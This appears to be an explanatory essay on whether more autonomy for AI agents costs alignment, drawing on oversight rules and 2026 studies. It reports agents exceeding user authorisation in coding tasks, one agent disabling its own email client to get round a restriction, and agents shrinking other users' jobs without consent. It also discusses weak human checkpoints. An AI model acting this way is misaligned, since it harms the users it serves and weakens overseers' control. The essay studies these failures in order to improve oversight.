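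A history of approvals can make an agent look more reliable than it is, because reviewers may approve incorrect actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Suppose the payment agent makes five mistakes in 1,000 payments and the reviewer catches 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did. The reviewer would catch fewer than one on average, and the agent's error rate would appear to be about one-seventh of its true value. The company would do better to check a random sample of payments carefully against the original invoices before relaxing approval.

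### What official rules ask for

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act makes autonomy one of several factors in how a high-risk AI system must be overseen. It requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically.

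The article doesn't provide a scale of autonomy or a formula for working out how much oversight each level requires. Its most specific requirement applies to certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for uses such as law enforcement and border control.

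Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, which probably include an agent that screens job applicants but not one that pays invoices. The EU has also postponed the duties. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm CMS gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

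The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, asked for comments on the security of AI agents, due by 9 March 2026. The law firm Pillsbury lists human supervision, rules for escalating problems to people, and access controls among the topics. The request doesn't oblige companies to do anything, but it could shape later standards.

IMDA's framework is guidance rather than law, but it is more specific about agents. It recommends requiring human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends that, where possible, companies enforce limits in software rather than rely on instructions to the model, for example by blocking a tool the agent must not use.

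IMDA also recommends auditing the reviewers, including how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. Someone who approves 200 payments in a row, each within two seconds, would stand out on both measures. A company could also copy Anthropic's experiment and occasionally show reviewers harmless requests made to look dangerous. The share they reject would give the company its own estimate of d, the catch rate in the expected-loss calculation.

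## Does more independence cost alignment?

The usual argument for a tradeoff is that a more independent agent is more likely to stray from what its user wanted. People rarely specify everything they want when they give an agent a goal, and an independent agent fills the gaps with its own guesses. If it also stops at fewer checkpoints, people have fewer chances to correct a wrong guess before the agent acts on it.

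"Alignment" in this argument has its ordinary meaning, not Händler's narrower one. The evidence supports the claims about gaps and guesses fairly well. The claim about checkpoints is weaker, because it depends on people at the checkpoints noticing wrong guesses.

### Vague goals and missing checkpoints

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested what coding agents do with incomplete instructions. They built 69 routine software-maintenance tasks, each based on a real incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour, and worded each in 32 ways. Some wordings named the exact branch of code to delete, while others told the agent to delete "the old one" when several branches fit that description. The correct action for each task was the same in every wording, and the agents ran without asking for approval.

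Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of agent and model. Depending on the combination, the agent crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted, by changing the wrong thing, changing too much, or both. Vague targets were the main cause of changes to the wrong thing. Hints that a mistake would affect a shared or live system barely made the agents less likely to act. The researchers deliberately left most of the instructions incomplete, so these rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

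Users can make an agent less likely to overstep by stating what it is allowed to do. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt included such a statement. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none of the runs with it. The agent was equally independent in both conditions, so independence alone doesn't determine how often an agent oversteps.

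Qu and colleagues also compared four agent products in about 7,500 runs. The permissive products, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on which product it ran in. These results fit the claim that checkpoints help, but the products differ in other ways, and an agent that stops to ask also takes fewer actions that could go wrong.

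*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found a much smaller effect. Agents exceeded what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The average rate ranged only from 18.1% to 19.7% across the frameworks that ran the agents, and from 15.4% to 23.7% across models. Giving the models more time to reason sometimes lowered the rate and sometimes raised it.

A checkpoint also has to catch errors to be useful, and Anthropic's testers let most dangerous commands through. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked records of an agent's steps and missed small errors that had large effects. A new display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 12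 people's everyday AI use and found that their oversight often lapsed without their noticing.

Agents that are about equally accurate can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

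Removing a checkpoint reduces alignment only by as much as the checkpoint was improving it. In the simulated supply chain, the "user" approved every request, so an agent that stopped consulting it lost no corrections. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often, and these interruptions may replace some of the lost corrections.

### Two axes instead of one

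Händler treats autonomy and alignment as separate axes that a designer can set independently, rather than as opposite ends of one line, though he grants that a highly autonomous system may stray from its purpose. Each axis has three levels, which gives nine combinations.

| | Architects fix the process | Agents adapt the process | Agents devise the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users can adjust it during a run** | User-supervised automation | User-collaborative adaptation | User-responsive autonomy |
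| **Users can adjust it before a run** | User-guided automation | User-guided adaptation | User-guided autonomy |
| **Users can't adjust it** | Rule-driven automation | Pre-configured adaptation | Bounded autonomy |

The four corners are easiest to see in the invoice example:

- **Rule-driven automation:** a script pays invoices in fixed steps, and the clerk can't change anything. Händler recommends this for repetitive, well-defined tasks.
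- **User-supervised automation:** the steps are still fixed, but the clerk can correct the script while it runs, for example by changing a total it has misread. This suits work that follows a script but needs feedback.
- **Bounded autonomy:** the agents work out how to check and pay each invoice, within limits that the architects built in and the clerk can't change. This suits complex tasks with firm limits. HuggingGPT came closest to this corner.
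- **User-responsive autonomy:** the agents work out the steps, and the clerk can redirect them at any point. This suits complex work in unpredictable conditions.

A company that moves from bounded to user-responsive autonomy gives the clerk more control, and its agents still plan their own work. But Händler doesn't think every system should end up there. He expects fixed rules to be more reliable for a predictable routine.

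His scores for the seven systems from 2023 don't show an obvious trade-off either. HuggingGPT had the most autonomy and gave users no way to adjust it, while SuperAGI, which tied for second, gave users the most options. Seven systems are too few to establish a pattern, though, and some of the alignment scores are doubtful.

Händler concedes, though, that a high alignment level doesn't mean the controls work well. If the clerk could redirect the agents at any time, but they produced messages faster than anyone could read, the system would still be at the highest alignment level. His nine combinations therefore show that an independent system can have controls for its user, but not that it will do what the user wants. The trade-off argument is about what the system does, so the two axes don't refute it.

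### When fixed parts restrain free ones

A system can also combine high and low autonomy in its different parts. According to Händler, the tools available in a system with little autonomy limit which agents are useful, and those agents limit how they can collaborate and what tasks the system can do. In a highly autonomous system, the agents, their collaboration and their tools adapt to the user's goal. The systems he scored mixed the two patterns.

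Mixing fixed and free parts in a system can keep the free parts under control. Händler regards fixed parts, such as Auto-GPT's predefined set of tools, as a form of built-in alignment. For example, the invoice agents could plan freely, but if their only payment tool rejected anything over 500 euros, no plan could produce a larger single payment. They could still split a 900-euro bill into two payments, so the limit would have to cover the total as well.

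Mismatched levels can also make a system fail. In Händler's example, the agents divide up a goal and organise their work freely, but rigid rules determine which outside resources they can reach. They make a plan that relies on an external data source, then find they can't access it. For instance, the invoice agents might plan to check every new supplier in a company register, then get stuck at the first one because they can't access the register.

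Händler suspects that such mismatches, or high autonomy without adequate constraints, caused some of the endless loops and dead ends he observed while trying out the systems. This is plausible, but he didn't count the failures or change the level of one part at a time to see whether they stopped.

An agent can fail to finish a task without being misaligned. If the invoice agents stop and tell the clerk that they can't open the register, the restriction has delayed the work but done no harm. It is worse if they look for a way around the restriction, like the agent in *Agents of Chaos* that disabled its own email client. A fixed limit is therefore safer when the agents can report that they are blocked and have been told to do so.

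### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people rise as users give up control. They grade agents on five levels by how much of the program the model determines. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it picks a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue. At the top level, it writes and runs new code.

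Mitchell and colleagues examined how an agent's level of autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that risks to privacy, safety and security grow as autonomy increases. Errors also spread further, because a mistake that would only misinform a reader at the lowest level can lead an agent at a higher level to choose the wrong tool and then take a series of wrong steps. Some benefits grow too, since a more autonomous agent can help with more kinds of task and needs less guidance.

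Mitchell and colleagues consider the top level different in kind because the agent can write its own code, and developers can't foresee everything it might write. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can block dangerous actions in advance. The researchers conclude that developers should build only semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People found the error by comparing different warning systems.

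Their case relies on earlier research, product descriptions and examples. They didn't measure how fast risk rises, or whether it ever rises faster than the benefits. Their definition of "fully autonomous" also varies. Their table assigns the top level to any agent that creates and runs code, which would include a coding agent whose user approves every command. Their text refers more narrowly to agents that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Their argument is much stronger against this narrower group.

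Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that more automation need not mean less human control. He traces the opposite assumption to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, which runs from a person deciding everything to a computer that ignores the person. He plots automation and human control on separate axes and illustrates them with four ways of giving pain medication in a hospital.

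| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient presses a trigger for each dose, and a timer prevents doses too close together | The patient presses a trigger, and the device uses sensors and machine learning to choose a safe dose |
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The device chooses the doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |

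A phone camera also combines high automation with high human control. It sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, while the user frames the picture, previews the result and can tap the screen to change the focus.

Shneiderman accepts low human control for devices such as airbags and pacemakers, which have to act too fast for a person to intervene. He also warns against too much automation and too much human control. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control system relied on a single sensor. The manual didn't describe the system, and pilots had no training in overriding it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes, which is why the pain pump needs a timer. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the framework and treats over-automation and over-control as separate failures with separate risks.

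Shneiderman agrees with Mitchell and colleagues that people should usually keep control. They disagree about whether people must lose control as a machine does more, and Shneiderman's camera example shows that they need not. But a camera has a narrow job, and its user can see the picture before taking it. Someone who asks an agent to reorganise a company's accounts gets no such preview. Shneiderman places complex, poorly understood tasks at the research frontier, and he leaves objective measures of control and autonomy to later work. His examples show that high automation and high control can coexist in well-understood devices, but they don't yet show this for agents with open-ended goals.

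### When a team is less careful than one agent

Recent experiments with teams of agents seem at first to support the trade-off. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all using the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The researchers made these goals incompatible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

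With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result for a team on one task therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

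Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The coders worked on separate modules. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program and discover that it missed sick patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem when they found it.

The researchers tried several changes to the team. For each change, the table shows the increase in the share of sepsis cases caught compared with the ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models. The last column shows how much of that increase remained after statistically adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix.

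| Arrangement | Advantage over the ordinary team | Advantage after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with both a document and a lead | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. Before the work began, the manager wrote the safety document, which set out requirements for the whole system. The document seems to have worked by making agents' decisions more cautious, and it hardly changed how often they tested the program. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. Telling every coder they were personally responsible didn't reliably help either.

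The explanation is less certain than the gap. A Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour after learning how each run had turned out, which could have influenced its labels. In the recommender task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which testing, discovery and fixing consistently explained part of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues also treat the single agent's choice between safety and savings as the correct one. That is reasonable when a missed case is fatal, but less obviously so for a news recommender.

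The failure was organisational, because no agent had both the job of checking the whole program and the authority to fix it. It wasn't caused by coders overstepping their roles, since they mostly kept to their assigned modules and the most effective single change gave one of them more freedom to act. These results also don't show that independence from people does harm, because no person supervised either the single agent or the team.

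### When each person has their own agent

Agents that serve different people face another problem, because their users may want incompatible things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served a whole group (a coordinator) with teams in which each user had their own agent. In its 77 scenarios, the users shared a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, for teams whose agents could message each other.

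| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | Team | Team with the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | Above the coordinator for 4 and 8 users, but not for 16 |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Value of the code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 95% |

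In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, averaging between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher for the group, so an agent can improve the overall result while treating individual users badly.

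The personal assistants had a simpler problem. The agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the user's request, but it had received the request before ordering only 47% to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran the Claude teams' failed attempts with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% of reruns with no changes to the setup. Letting only a team leader place the order made almost no difference (47%).

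Other settings needed different fixes. The computing budget needed a leader to rank jobs by value, and the agents handling the code queue needed to know the release manager's priorities. In the clinic, the agents needed firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives. The improved scores show that a team can close the gap with coordinators while each user keeps a separate agent, but not that teams are better, because the coordinators apparently didn't get these extra instructions.

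This also looks like a result of poor organisation, because no person supervised the coordinators either. The rule about unread messages worked as Händler describes, with one fixed step restraining otherwise free agents.

But someone has to be able to impose such a rule. Paliskara and colleagues point out that shared workspaces may have no leader or common instructions. If two companies' purchasing agents compete for a supplier's last delivery slot, neither company can appoint a leader over both agents. The supplier could set rules for its own booking system, but it may have little reason to care which company needs the delivery more.
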